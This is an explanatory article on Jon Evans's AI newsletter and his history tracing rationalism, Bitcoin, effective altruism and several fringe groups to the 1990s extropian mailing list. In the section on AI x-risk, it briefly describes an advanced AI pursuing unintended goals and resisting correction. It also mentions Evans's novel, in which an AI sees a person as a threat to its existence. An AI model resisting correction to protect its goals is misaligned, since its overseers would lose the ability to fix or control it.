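# Gradient Ascendant: Jon Evans's newsletter on AI and its history "Extropia's Children"

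## Jon Evans, the newsletter and the 1990s extropians

*Gradient Ascendant* is a Substack newsletter about artificial intelligence that Jon Evans, a Canadian novelist and software engineer, has written since about October 2022. Its best-known work is "Extropia's Children", a seven-chapter history that traces Bitcoin and several present-day movements to a 1990s email list. The list's members called themselves extropians. They were technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the other limits of human bodies and minds.

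The newsletter's title plays on gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. Evans describes the contents loosely, as "AI/ML research, applications, prospects, weirdness, cultural impact, history, etc." It is fairly safe to infer that the newsletter launched in mid-October 2022, some six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reader saved a copy of Evans's *Language is our latent space* six hours after it came out, and that copy has the line "Launched 5 months ago" near the foot. *Language, LLMs, and culture* (2023), a blog post with a long quotation from the essay, gives the essay's date as 14 March 2023.

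According to Reletter's *Gradient Ascendant*, an entry in a newsletter directory, Evans had published 78 issues by June 2026, all of them free. Reletter labels the newsletter weekly, but 78 issues in about 44 months is an average of one every two and a half weeks, and the latest five were spread over roughly four months. Those five included an essay on why large language models (LLMs), the text-continuing systems behind chatbots, write badly even when their prose is flawless, and a guide to running an AI agent on a hobbyist's computer. Reletter shows subscriber numbers only to paying customers.

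### Rationalists, effective altruism and AI x-risk

Evans (2023) gathered the seven chapters, with updates, into a single post, *Extropia's Children Redux*. In it he names rationalism, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and modern AI philosophy as descendants of the extropians' mailing list.

The rationalists are the community that formed around the website LessWrong and related blogs. They study predictable errors in human judgement in order to reason better, and they worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded both LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is devoted to those dangers. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 5*, Evans calls him the "driving force behind rationalism" and remarks that he seems to think humanity is already doomed.

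Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some members favor cheap, well-tested help for people who are poor or ill now. Others give priority to the long-term future. They argue that far more people may live then than are alive today, so preventing extinction would outweigh almost anything else a donor could fund. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 4*, Evans asks which of the two the movement is really about and notes that some adherents answer "both".

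AI x-risk, short for existential risk from AI, is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, such as people surviving but losing all say over their future. The usual worry is that a system much more capable than its makers will pursue goals they did not intend. Such a system would have reason to resist correction, which would stop it from reaching those goals. People who take the risk seriously disagree widely about how likely it is.

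### Evans's working life

Evans took a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Waterloo, where he studied neural networks, and then went into software. *About Jon*, the fuller of two biographies on his website, describes several careers at once. He wrote thrillers set mostly in the developing world. The first, *Dark Places*, won the Crime Writers of Canada's award for a first novel, and a later one, *Swarm*, is about networks of neural nets. He was also chief technology officer of HappyFunCorp, a software consultancy that grew from 8 people to 80 while he was there.

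AI moved to the centre of his fiction with *Exadelic*, which Tor published in 2023. In the novel, an offshoot of the US military trains an AI in what people have called black magic. The AI learns to rewrite physical reality, then decides that an obscure Silicon Valley middle manager is the main threat to its existence. Although the premise is fantasy rather than a forecast, Evans was selling a story about a dangerous AI in the same year that he published the Redux.

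For a decade he also wrote a weekly column for the technology news site TechCrunch, about 500 pieces in all. Webit's *Jon Evans*, his speaker biography for a technology conference, describes him as having written about blockchains, and occasionally written code for them, since 2011, when Bitcoin was two years old. He therefore covered the blockchain part of the history in "Extropia's Children" as a reporter from nearly the start.

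In 2019 he became founding director of the GitHub Archive Program, which stores the world's open-source software on microfilm beneath an Arctic mountain in Svalbard, where it should last a thousand years. That job has little to do with AI, but his later ones do. In *About The Author*, the shorter biography, Evans writes that most of his work since 2022 has centred on it.

Evans first worked as an engineer at Metaculus, a company that collects and combines people's forecasts of future events. He gives no dates for the job, but what he writes about 2022 and the date of his next venture suggest he was there from about 2022 to early 2024. He then co-founded Dispatch AI, a startup that used LLMs to read a software team's code, task lists, chat messages and designs, and to write reports on the project for managers. In *Dispatch #2*, an undated issue of the company's own newsletter, The Dispatch,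 the team marks three months of full-time work, looks forward to the summer and discusses Google's new AI search results, all of which fits late spring 2024. The founders said they were "very picky" about what information they gave the models and how they prepared it, because the quality of that information limits the quality of a model's answers.

Evans then rejoined former Metaculus colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that applies AI to hard research questions. On 6 May 2025, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) presented *Deep Research Bench*, a test of AI agents that do research on the web. Because the web changes, agents tested at different times would be searching different material, so the team scraped a large set of pages and froze them. They wrote 89 research tasks in eight categories, had skilled people work out the answers, and checked that agents searching the frozen pages did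 about as well as agents on the live web. They also automatically searched the agents' long working records for hallucinations, bad use of tools and forgetting.

The last job on the list is at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division of the company that owns Facebook. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) covered the division on 20 August 2025, when it was new and still taking shape, so Evans cannot have joined much before that summer. By June 2026 his biography on Reletter listed Meta under "Previously", so he was there for a year at most. The Decoder described four groups working on Meta's AI: long-term research, large models, product research and infrastructure. Evans does not say which group he was in. He gives his title, in quotation marks, as "solutions architect", which usually means someone who fits existing technology to a particular need.

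Evans's work at Metaculus matters most to how far readers should trust the history. Dan Schwarz, then the company's new chief technology officer, advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote that Metaculus was "well funded by Open Philanthropy", a foundation that has funded much of the movement's work, including work on AI risk. Schwarz later co-founded FutureSearch, whose head of engineering had worked for charities aligned with effective altruism. Evans therefore had colleagues who knew the movement from the inside, and at Metaculus his employer depended partly on its money. He may already have worked there when the first chapter appeared in 2022. If so, he had an obvious reason to go easy on the movement, but he does not seem to have done so, since the series covers cult-like communities.

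Evans's work at Dispatch AI, FutureSearch and Meta came after the history, so it can have influenced only his later writing. Earning a living from LLMs gave him a financial reason to think well of them, but it also gave him a close view of how they fail, which few columnists have.

### The extropians in their own words

The movement began with Max More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, who studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he met Tom Morrow, and the two worked out the ideas together. The best contemporary portrait is McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*. McClellan found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians with their own handshake, their own slang and, in several cases, new names. The movement's institute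 operated from an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted it was scraping by.

More wrote the group's creed and revised it several times. One version, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), defines extropy as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". An extropian is someone who wants more of it. More presents the philosophy as one kind of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of their bodies and minds. Transhumanism has older roots, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with a desire for new capacities that Bostrom considers as old as the species.

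The 1998 creed has seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. The last will be familiar to anyone who knows the rationalists. Under that principle, More writes that people can "progressively overcome" their cognitive and sensory biases through science, that every belief must be open to testing, and that extropians should prefer admitting an error to looking infallible.

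The 1995 version had only five principles, and its politics were blunter. One principle was "spontaneous order", by which More chiefly meant the free market. He listed democracy with feudalism and authoritarianism as arrangements that society was evolving away from. By 1998 "open society" had replaced "spontaneous order", and More favoured the rule of law and disclaimed attachment to any particular economic structure. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described a group that wanted every technology as fast as possible and an end to governments. The wish to end governments fitted the 1995 version better than the one current when he wrote. Members may well have been more radical than their stated principles. In McClellan's article, More proposes private ownership of the oceans and the air as a cure for pollution.

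The group was active mostly on its mailing list, where McClellan reports that the keenest members posted long transhumanist tracts every night. The list's size is uncertain. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members of the movement and another 500 people who followed the list. Jules Evans, who is a different writer from Jon, puts the list at about 100 people in a passage in *Posts Tagged ‘extropianism’*. The lower figure might include only the regular posters, or it might be for a different year. One reason to prefer McClellan's number is that he was reporting at the time, though the list would be small even by his count.

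It is famous for who was there. Jules Evans names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky, More, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later became a leading writer on existential risk. Jon Evans opens his history with the arrival of Yudkowsky, whom he calls a "teenage supergenius" (Evans, 2022, *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*). McClellan's 1995 account mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom, and treats Robin Hanson as the chief thinker. Hanson wanted an "ideas futures" market in which people would bet on which claims would turn out true. Metaculus pools forecasts for much the same purpose. More does thank "Nicholas Bostrom," among others, for comments on the 1998 draft of his own document.

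Above all, the extropians expected to go on living. More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes its customers after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He told McClellan that the objections to this were irrational. In the 1995 principles he treats freezing as an interim measure. The long-term possibility was "uploading", the transfer of a personality from its biological body into something better. One member told McClellan that he looked forward to having several bodies and several copies of himself. Other methods were less ambitious. In *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* Jules Evans finds advertisements for mail-order smart drugs in the group's magazine, *Extropy*, and quotes More's prediction that parents would choose their children's genes.

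AI had a modest place in all this, and More was optimistic about it. In 1998 he lists fifteen technologies that would speed up the transformation of human life, and artificial intelligence comes tenth, between fast electronic communications and neuroscience. He expects people to merge with their machines eventually. In 1995 he had also mentioned the Singularity, a point after which change is too fast for anyone to foresee what follows, but only as something that "some of us" expected, and he left it out of the later version. He asks for care in developing powerful technologies, but he names no danger from AI and writes that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us". Anyone who traces the fear of AI to this group has to explain how that optimism turned into fear.

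The extropians also lacked the concern for future generations that drives much of effective altruism. More told McClellan that they wanted a clean planet because they planned to be on it: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves."

Neither version of the creed mentions digital money. The nearest thing in the 1995 text is More's praise for market prices, which he thought carried more information than any person or organisation could gather, and for power spread among many independent agents. McClellan also describes Stego, a free program that concealed a message in the least significant bits of a harmless-looking file, released by Romana Machado, an extropian who worked at Apple. A designer of electronic cash could use the ideas of privacy without permission and trade without a central authority. But these ideas were common among libertarian programmers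 of the time, so the case for a link to Bitcoin has to rest on what particular members of the list later wrote and built.

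## The history told in "Extropia's Children", 2022 and 2023

In his summary of chapter 1, "The Wunderkind", Evans writes that the teenage Yudkowsky's arrival on the extropians' list led, "via Harry Potter", to effective altruism, the AI-risk movement, "bizarre cults" and Bitcoin. Yudkowsky later wrote a popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction.

Chapter 2 is probably about the cults, since no other chapter seems to cover them. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 3* (2022), titled "Extropicoin Extrapolated", is about Bitcoin, and chapter 4, "What You Owe The Future", is about effective altruism. Evans turns from history to the danger of AI itself in chapter 5. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 6* (2022), titled "Geeks for Monarchy Redux", covers neoreaction, an online political movement that rejects democracy in favour of monarchy or other authoritarian rule. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 7* (2022)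 returns to the danger of AI.

"Extropia's Children" argues that the list helped shape Yudkowsky, whose writing built LessWrong, and that people from LessWrong then joined or started the later movements. It traces Bitcoin directly to the list.

| Link | Chapter | What the link mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing list to Yudkowsky's early writing | 1 | Documents: dated emails and essays |
| Yudkowsky's writing to LessWrong | 1 | Documents, and surveys of readers |
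| Mailing list to Bitcoin | 3 | Shared membership, and some magazine articles |
| LessWrong to cult-like groups | Probably 2 | Shared membership |
| LessWrong to effective altruism | 4 | Shared membership, and surveys |
| LessWrong to neoreaction | 6 | Shared membership, on a very small scale |
| All of them as one family | Whole series | Evans's interpretation |

Evans summarizes the claims in a sentence or two, without the arguments for them. Readers can check his summaries against old emails, reader surveys and other writers' accounts.

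Of the kinds of evidence in the table that count at all, shared membership is the weakest. If many early Bitcoin enthusiasts had been on the extropians' list, the list might have given them the idea, or it might have attracted libertarian programmers who would have worked on digital money anyway. In the second case, closing the list in 1992 would have changed little. To tell these explanations apart, a historian needs to know what people read and when.

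Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists chapters 4 and 5 under 2025, which must be a mistake, because the Redux of 5 June 2023 links to all seven chapters. It lists chapters 6 and 7 under 2022. If Evans published the chapters in order, the whole series, which covers three decades of history, came out between the newsletter's launch in mid-October 2022 and the end of that year.

### From the mailing list to LessWrong

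Yudkowsky mentioned his membership of the list in an email of 28 November 1996, *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), to someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine. Several extropians had talked about inviting this person to join them, but nobody had done it. Yudkowsky, who was 17, wrote that "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people" and that he was inviting the person himself. He added that nanotechnology was minor compared with the technologies that could raise human intelligence.

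He had started an essay on that subject ten days earlier. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) is, according to its subtitle, a practical guide to raising intelligence by brain surgery with the technology of the day. The law is that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. Simple changes to the brain have had a very long time to evolve, so if one of them made people much cleverer without a drawback, everyone would probably have it by now. Someone who gets cleverer by a simple change should therefore expect to be worse off in some other way. Yudkowsky called such a person an Algernon, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story.

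All this is close to More's creed, which includes the hope of overcoming the limits of the mind. In both documents Yudkowsky writes enthusiastically about how to make people more intelligent. So the list may well explain why he cared about superhuman intelligence, but not why he came to fear it.

Yudkowsky's early essays are less reliable evidence than his emails, because he kept revising them. He updated *Algernon's Law* in February 1999, for example. In the comments on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a LessWrong post, one reader wondered how an essay from 1996 could mention the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which was founded in 2000. The earliest version anyone in the discussion could find was one he had updated in 2000, with links to the institute's new website. A historian who used that version as evidence of what he thought at 17 could be quoting changes he made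 at 20.

The list's records are incomplete. In *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a fellow member named Harvey Newstrom tells Yudkowsky that the list was once open only to paying members, who could not pass posts on to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky, who had been under the impression that the list began in 1996, replied, largely in capitals, that five years of posts by some of the most intelligent people on the planet were gone. Individual members may have kept copies, but the surviving record is much better for Yudkowsky's years on the list than for the early 1990s, which matter most for Bitcoin.

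A decade passed between Yudkowsky's first posts to the list and his most influential writing. In November 2006 he and Robin Hanson, whom McClellan had treated as the extropians' chief thinker, became the main writers of a group blog on human rationality called Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong. The posts, known as the Sequences, are a long course in reasoning that covers common errors of judgement and Bayes' theorem, a rule for how much evidence should change a belief. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan credits the Sequences with drawing the rationalist community together.

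The connection between the extropians and LessWrong is the best supported of those Evans draws. Two former extropians wrote most of the blog that LessWrong grew out of, and many of the site's first users came from that blog, the extropians' mailing list or a later transhumanist list called SL4.

Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in 2010, after LessWrong had opened. In the story, a scientifically educated Harry runs experiments on magic. Yudkowsky published it in instalments, which sent readers to posts on LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through the story. That is a large share for a piece of fan fiction, and it justifies Evans's "via Harry Potter" as a description of how the community grew. But most respondents had found the site in other ways, and a community would have existed without the story.

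Brennan says the rationalist community has hosted perhaps half a dozen of the groups that Evans calls cults, all of them small and with very strange beliefs.

### Bitcoin leaves the chain early

Bitcoin's network started running in January 2009, a month before LessWrong opened and a year before the first instalment of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. These dates rule out a literal reading of Evans's summary of chapter 1, in which Yudkowsky and Harry Potter led to Bitcoin.

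In chapter 3, Evans writes that many of the cypherpunks of the 1990s were also extropians. The cypherpunks were programmers who wanted to protect privacy and individual freedom through cryptography, and they had their own mailing list. He adds, as a riddle, that because of this overlap the person most closely connected with Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, is "certainly no longer alive" and yet, some would argue, "still not actually dead".

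The answer must be Hal Finney, a programmer and extropian. *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reprints an October 2014 article in which Prisco calls Finney the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction. Alcor, which More had joined in the hope of being revived, preserved Finney at low temperature on 28 August 2014. Prisco asked readers not to tell Finney's friends that he had "passed away". Extropians had often discussed this kind of preservation on their mailing list.

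The riddle is a good one, but it proves less than it seems to. The overlap between the two groups explains why an early Bitcoin user had himself frozen, but not why anybody invented Bitcoin.

The better evidence for that concerns an earlier form of digital money. Aaron van Wirdum recounts in Bitcoin Magazine's *How The Extropian Quest For Digital Cash Secured Our Trips To The Stars* that the cryptographer David Chaum worried about who would keep the ledger of electronic payments. Whoever controlled it could see who was paying whom and how much, change balances, or block payments. Chaum feared that governments would end up with this power. In the early 1990s he founded DigiCash, which let customers of ordinary banks pay each other in ordinary currencies without revealing who they were. Finney was already an extropian when he learned of Chaum's work.

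Bitcoin addresses the same worry more radically. It does without banks and ordinary currencies, and a network of computers jointly keeps the ledger so that no single keeper can alter it. An extropian who had followed Chaum's work would have understood at once what Nakamoto was trying to do, which fits Finney's early interest.

The group's magazine also partly makes up for the missing emails. According to Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of its contents, the magazine ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Two men on the extropians' mailing list also wrote for it. Finney wrote two articles, and Nick Szabo, who later designed a forerunner of Bitcoin called bit gold, wrote four.

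Wei Dai's testimony, however, suggests that his work did not influence Bitcoin's design. The LessWrong post *A double feature on the Extropians* lists Dai among the prominent members, along with Finney and Szabo, and he later became a well-known contributor to LessWrong. In the 1990s he described a scheme much like Bitcoin, which Nakamoto cited. When asked about this on LessWrong, Dai replied that his connection with Bitcoin was slight. As he understood it, Nakamoto had reinvented the idea and learned of his article only afterwards. He also pointed out that in his scheme, unlike Bitcoin, nobody could make large profits by creating new money. If Dai is right, Nakamoto could have picked up similar ideas elsewhere or worked them out alone.

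Evans was not the first to claim that Bitcoin had extropian origins. Prisco had written in 2014 that Bitcoin had roots in the philosophy, and Bitcoin Magazine ran van Wirdum's article on 31 May 2022 with the line "Before they were cypherpunks, the forefathers of Bitcoin were Extropians." Evans went further by placing Bitcoin in the same history as LessWrong and effective altruism, which is his interpretation. Members of the extropian mailing list figure in the past of all three, but Yudkowsky's writing, which connects the rest of that history, had no influence on Bitcoin.

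### Effective altruism and the FTX update

Evans seems to have taken the title of chapter 4 from *What We Owe the Future*, an August 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. In the chapter, Evans asks whether the movement is for people alive now or for "trillions of future humans". The question matters to the history because the two aims have different origins.

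Effective altruism first aimed to help the poor. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by a disappointed supporter, puts the movement's beginning in the late 2000s and early 2010s and reduces it to two ideas: people who live comfortably in rich countries owe help to the poorest people in the world, and the best charities do so much more good per dollar than the worst that choosing well matters as much as giving at all. The essayist joined through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, when it was still a Facebook group. Neither idea depends on the extropians or on Yudkowsky, so the essay gives effective altruism a separate origin, even though it criticizes the movement for later becoming entangled with cults and losing years to dead ends.

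LessWrong brought in many of effective altruism's early members. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through the site. By 2020 the figure was 8.2%. In 2016, 664 of 3,060 respondents to a survey of LessWrong users, or about 22%, called themselves effective altruists. The 2014 figure best supports Evans's account because it shows people moving from LessWrong to effective altruism, while the 2016 figure shows only that the two groups overlapped.

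There was also a financial link. James Miller, an economist who had donated to the Singularity Institute, later wrote that one purpose of LessWrong was to persuade people to give to charity rationally, and that Yudkowsky correctly hoped some of the money would come to the institute. That is fairly close to effective altruism's central idea, and it already included concern about the danger from AI. Evans's line of descent therefore works well for the part of the movement that worries about AI, but much less well for the part that pays for mosquito nets.

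The Redux brought the story up to June 2023. According to an AI-generated abstract in Stafforini's bibliography, Evans gave each chapter its own update. The updates include the effects of FTX's collapse on effective altruism and new information about key individuals.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022, probably while the series was coming out. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Evans had therefore asked what purpose effective altruism served either just before its worst scandal or as it broke. By the time of the Redux, he could consider seven months of consequences, but the trial had not yet taken place.

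Bankman-Fried matters to Evans's argument because he reunited two movements descended from the extropians, making a fortune from cryptocurrency and giving to effective altruism. He did not inherit the combination from the extropians, however. Morris, in *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity*, traces it to a pitch from MacAskill, who was recommending "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. In Morris's account, MacAskill warned Bankman-Fried against betting too heavily on his own ability to change the world directly. Morris reads the advice as a hedge against the fear of being mediocre, which is a harsh view. On either reading, Bankman-Fried needed a lucrative business such as cryptocurrency.

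In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that FTX's bankruptcy administrators wanted back about $5 million in grants from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Some of the money had gone towards buying a conference campus in Berkeley. The grants are good evidence that effective altruism and the rationalists had close ties in 2022, but they are little help in tracing the origins of either.

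### Neoreactionaries on a site for rational thinking

Evans is at his most hostile in chapter 6, where he asks how a purpose-built home for rational thinking came to attract a "tiny but thriving coterie" of people who want monarchy in place of democracy and whom he describes as far-right authoritarian racists. He took the chapter's title from "Geeks for Monarchy", an article on neoreaction that TechCrunch published in 2013, when he was a columnist there.

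"Tiny" is certainly right. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 28 of the 3,060 respondents, or less than 1%, called themselves neoreactionary. Some neoreactionaries had their own blogs by then, including More Right, which a LessWrong participant had founded, so a survey taken a few years earlier might have found more of them. Later surveys show no sign of a drift towards monarchism. Among 558 users in 2023, the largest groups were liberals at 32%, libertarians at 25% and social democrats at 22%. Yudkowsky has strongly rejected neoreaction.

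The usual answer to Evans's question is that LessWrong allowed discussion of eugenics and of evolutionary explanations for human behaviour, which interested neoreactionaries. A site whose members value considering any claim on its merits also tends to tolerate people whom other forums would throw out. This explains why neoreactionaries came and could stay, but it isn't evidence that learning about cognitive bias turns people against democracy.

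Neoreaction began outside LessWrong. Curtis Yarvin, usually counted as one of the movement's founders, started his blog under the name Mencius Moldbug in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. The AI-generated abstract of the Redux lists "the emergence of neoreactionary thought" among the outcomes of the extropian lineage. That is a stronger claim than Evans makes in his own summary, where he asks only why the site attracted neoreactionaries.

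In his 1995 creed, More dismissed both democracy and authoritarianism. He wanted markets and scattered power instead of rulers, whereas the neoreactionaries want a ruler, so his dismissal of democracy probably doesn't show an older connection to them.

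## How the history compares with other accounts, 2023 to 2026

Two days before Evans published the Redux, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok announced that he had been reading the extropians' old emails. In *A double feature on the Extropians*, he writes that he was "constantly surprised" by how much of the present debate about AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996. Robin Hanson's "great filter" argument, for example, dates from that year. Hanson reasoned that because we see no sign of alien civilisations, at least one step between dead matter and a species that spreads through space must be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of us, our prospects are poor.

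The arguments may be older than 1996. A comment under Luke's *AI Risk Opportunity*, a LessWrong timeline of early ideas about AI risk, describes an archive that runs from 1998 to 2003. The archive also has posts from 1996 and 1997, which members may have meant to keep private. It has nothing earlier, so members could have been making these arguments for years before Yudkowsky joined. That would help explain how Yudkowsky came to fear superhuman intelligence. If Tabarrok is right, other members probably already had reasons to fear it.

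The LessWrong post *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a tool for browsing the archive and counts 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Jules Evans's figure of about 100 people therefore cannot include everyone who posted.

Tabarrok's other piece looks back at forecasts from 1995. Eric Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other extropians estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines would consume asteroids and reproduce. Neither has happened, so any estimate of a year before 2026 was too optimistic, though later ones could still prove right.

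Members knew that some of their ideas came from earlier thinkers. In *PREDICTION*, a post to the list on 2 December 1996, Sullivan (1996) recommended a May 1961 magazine article by G. Harry Stine and said it contained many of the key ideas behind the singularity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled discussing something similar with John von Neumann in the 1950s. So the list brought together older ideas, and their history began before Evans's account does.

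*The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a set of notes on an essay by a former administrator of the list, supports Evans's account of the list's influence. It describes Bitcoin, rationalism, prediction markets and the pursuit of human-level AI as "lineage not coincidence", because they share assumptions about information and individual agency. A former insider has an obvious reason to think the list mattered, but the administrator also had a link to DeepMind that doesn't depend on LessWrong. He was a director of the extropians' institute while working at an AI company with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

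### Leverage Research and other groups that went wrong

There is much more evidence for the phrase "bizarre cults" now than when Evans used it in 2022, but "cult" is a loose word. *The Observer* called the extropians a "Californian cult" in 1995, and they were a few hundred people with a magazine and an email list.

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to improve the world by understanding the human mind, and dissolved most of it in June 2019. Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, a professionally fact-checked history published on 1 July 2026, draws on interviews with Anders and several former employees, most of them named.

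Leverage had clear ties to the lineage Evans traces. Anders raised his first $100,000 by pitching the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn at a Singularity Summit, an event Yudkowsky had co-founded. One early employee came from LessWrong through a fellowship at MIRI, and another had found the rationalists through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. In 2013 Leverage organised the first effective altruist community conference and held it on its own premises.

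Leverage drew people and money, but few of its central ideas, from the rationalists and effective altruists. Anders started from Descartes, Spinoza and Kant, and developed what he called Connection Theory during his doctorate. According to the theory, people have basic goals, and their habits follow from beliefs about how to reach them, so finding and changing the belief can change the habit. Staff drew box-and-arrow diagrams of their own minds to find such beliefs. They later added "bodywork", a form of therapeutic touch, after a funder introduced them to energy healers. They dropped AI as a research area early on, after concluding that nobody could pursue it safely.

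It also gave up some of the caution one would expect of people interested in bias. Anders asked Tyler Alterman, a colleague with a background in cognitive science, whether he would need a controlled trial if a pill made him float off the ground for five minutes and another from the same jar did it again. Alterman and others concluded that they should look for large effects and trust what they saw. But a strong experience during a healing session isn't comparable to levitation, because suggestion can produce it. Another employee, Nevin Freeman, saw the problem. When colleagues said they could sense information from a person at a distance, he asked them to stand on the other side of a wall and say whether anyone was there. Nothing they showed him ruled out an ordinary explanation.

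On 4 July 2018 Emily Crotteau, who was unusually good at bodywork, called a safety meeting and presented a list of side effects, including bad headaches, fever and nausea. Her colleagues added panic attacks and paralysis. She wanted to slow the research down, and says Anders rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed she and her friends were trying to monopolise the technique. He was also under pressure because he had promised the investor Peter Thiel a year earlier that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of some discipline within three years.

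Later that year some of the staff came to believe that harmful mental objects, which a few of them called demons, could pass from person to person. One group asked a member to stop seeing a good friend for fear of infection. He refused and left the group. Colleagues there lived together, dated each other and acted as each other's therapists, and some foreigners' visas depended on the job.

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, had described this fear publicly in 2021. Laurenson supports Curzi's account of the fear but not all of her other claims. Former colleagues said Curzi had misrepresented what they called "séances", and Laurenson found little evidence for Curzi's belief that someone had suffered a psychotic break. Curzi declined to comment. Anders's own inquiry, published in 2022, attributed many of the bad experiences to an intense and unusual project and to the difficulty of psychological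 self-improvement. Neither Crotteau nor James Dama, another employee, feels fully recovered. Both took part in that inquiry and now say it "whitewashed" the organisation.

In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris calls Laurenson's history "paid propaganda". Laurenson accepted $35,000 for it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn helps finance. She thanks the fund in the article but doesn't mention Tallinn's connection to it. She does disclose that Dama is a close friend and that she was briefly engaged to Curtis Yarvin. Morris also objects that Laurenson describes lasting damage and then ends with an approving update on what everyone is doing now. Much of the rest of his piece is personal abuse that has no bearing on whether her facts are right.

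The grant is a conflict of interest and a good reason to discount Laurenson's kinder judgements, but it gives much less reason to doubt the damaging facts, which Morris himself relies on. He suggests that she admits some embarrassments to blunt the deeper question of whether billionaires fund such groups to keep clever young people from threatening their interests. He asserts that they do, but does not show that any funder intended this.

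Morris and Laurenson agree that Leverage hired several neoreactionaries, two of whom co-founded the right-wing magazine *Palladium* while working at Leverage. This slightly strengthens Evans's sixth chapter because, although neoreactionaries were rare on LessWrong, a few people can matter a good deal in a small organisation.

Brennan had already asked why such groups keep forming, in an essay that The Browser's *Rationalist Life* dates to 11 August 2025. Brennan is a rationalist and interviewed ten people from several groups, including some exes and the father of a child's best friend. These ties gave Brennan very good access to the groups but very little distance from them.

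Brennan puts some of the blame on the Sequences, which Brennan reads as promising that "there is an art of thinking better, and we've figured it out." The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, who are also least able to leave a bad group. Brennan partly defends Yudkowsky on the grounds that he has stayed out of community-building, discourages isolation and spends time with people who disagree with him.

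Most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves did the harm and weren't just an excuse for someone to control others. Rationalists admire people who act on an argument's conclusions, even strange ones. That is dangerous when the argument is wrong, and even more dangerous when the argument is someone else's. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

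The worst case is the Zizians, a small vegan anarchist group linked to six violent deaths. Brennan traces their violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In this version, one should always escalate when threatened. Rationalists had long discussed decision theory, so the Zizians got ideas as well as contacts from them. Brennan admits that this explanation is speculative, since the group has no former members to ask.

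Brennan's most useful finding is that groups that learned to program or wrote papers for outsiders tended to stay healthy, while groups that spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's minds did not. Even within Leverage, the team building a cryptocurrency called Reserve did better than the teams doing long psychological sessions. These teams shared a founder and similar surroundings, which makes the comparison fairly convincing, although steadier people may have preferred the practical work.

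Brennan's sources from Leverage said no single person was to blame. Morris thinks Anders sold himself as a cult leader. The July 2018 meeting suggests an account between these two, in which the staff frightened and hurt each other without orders from above, but Anders objected when one of them tried to slow things down.

### Effective altruism and transhumanism

More's creed is optimistic about technology, while much of today's AI debate is fearful. In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the underlying programme never changed, and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism".

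In her account, transhumanists who wanted academic respectability had to get away from the extropians' bad reputation. Goertzel wrote that the extropians wished to be rid of moral strictures "and eventually humanity itself". In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to renounce its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and campaign for technologies that were safe and fairly shared. Yudkowsky's institute was meanwhile presenting itself as a charity. In 2002, years before effective altruism had a name, it asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" That sentence is better evidence for Evans's line of descent than any survey, because it shows that the institute was already asking effective altruism's central question in support of work on AI.

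Gleiberman gives most weight to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should care far more about avoiding extinction than about settling space quickly. He held this even though he calculated that settling nearby galaxies one second sooner could mean more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional human lives.
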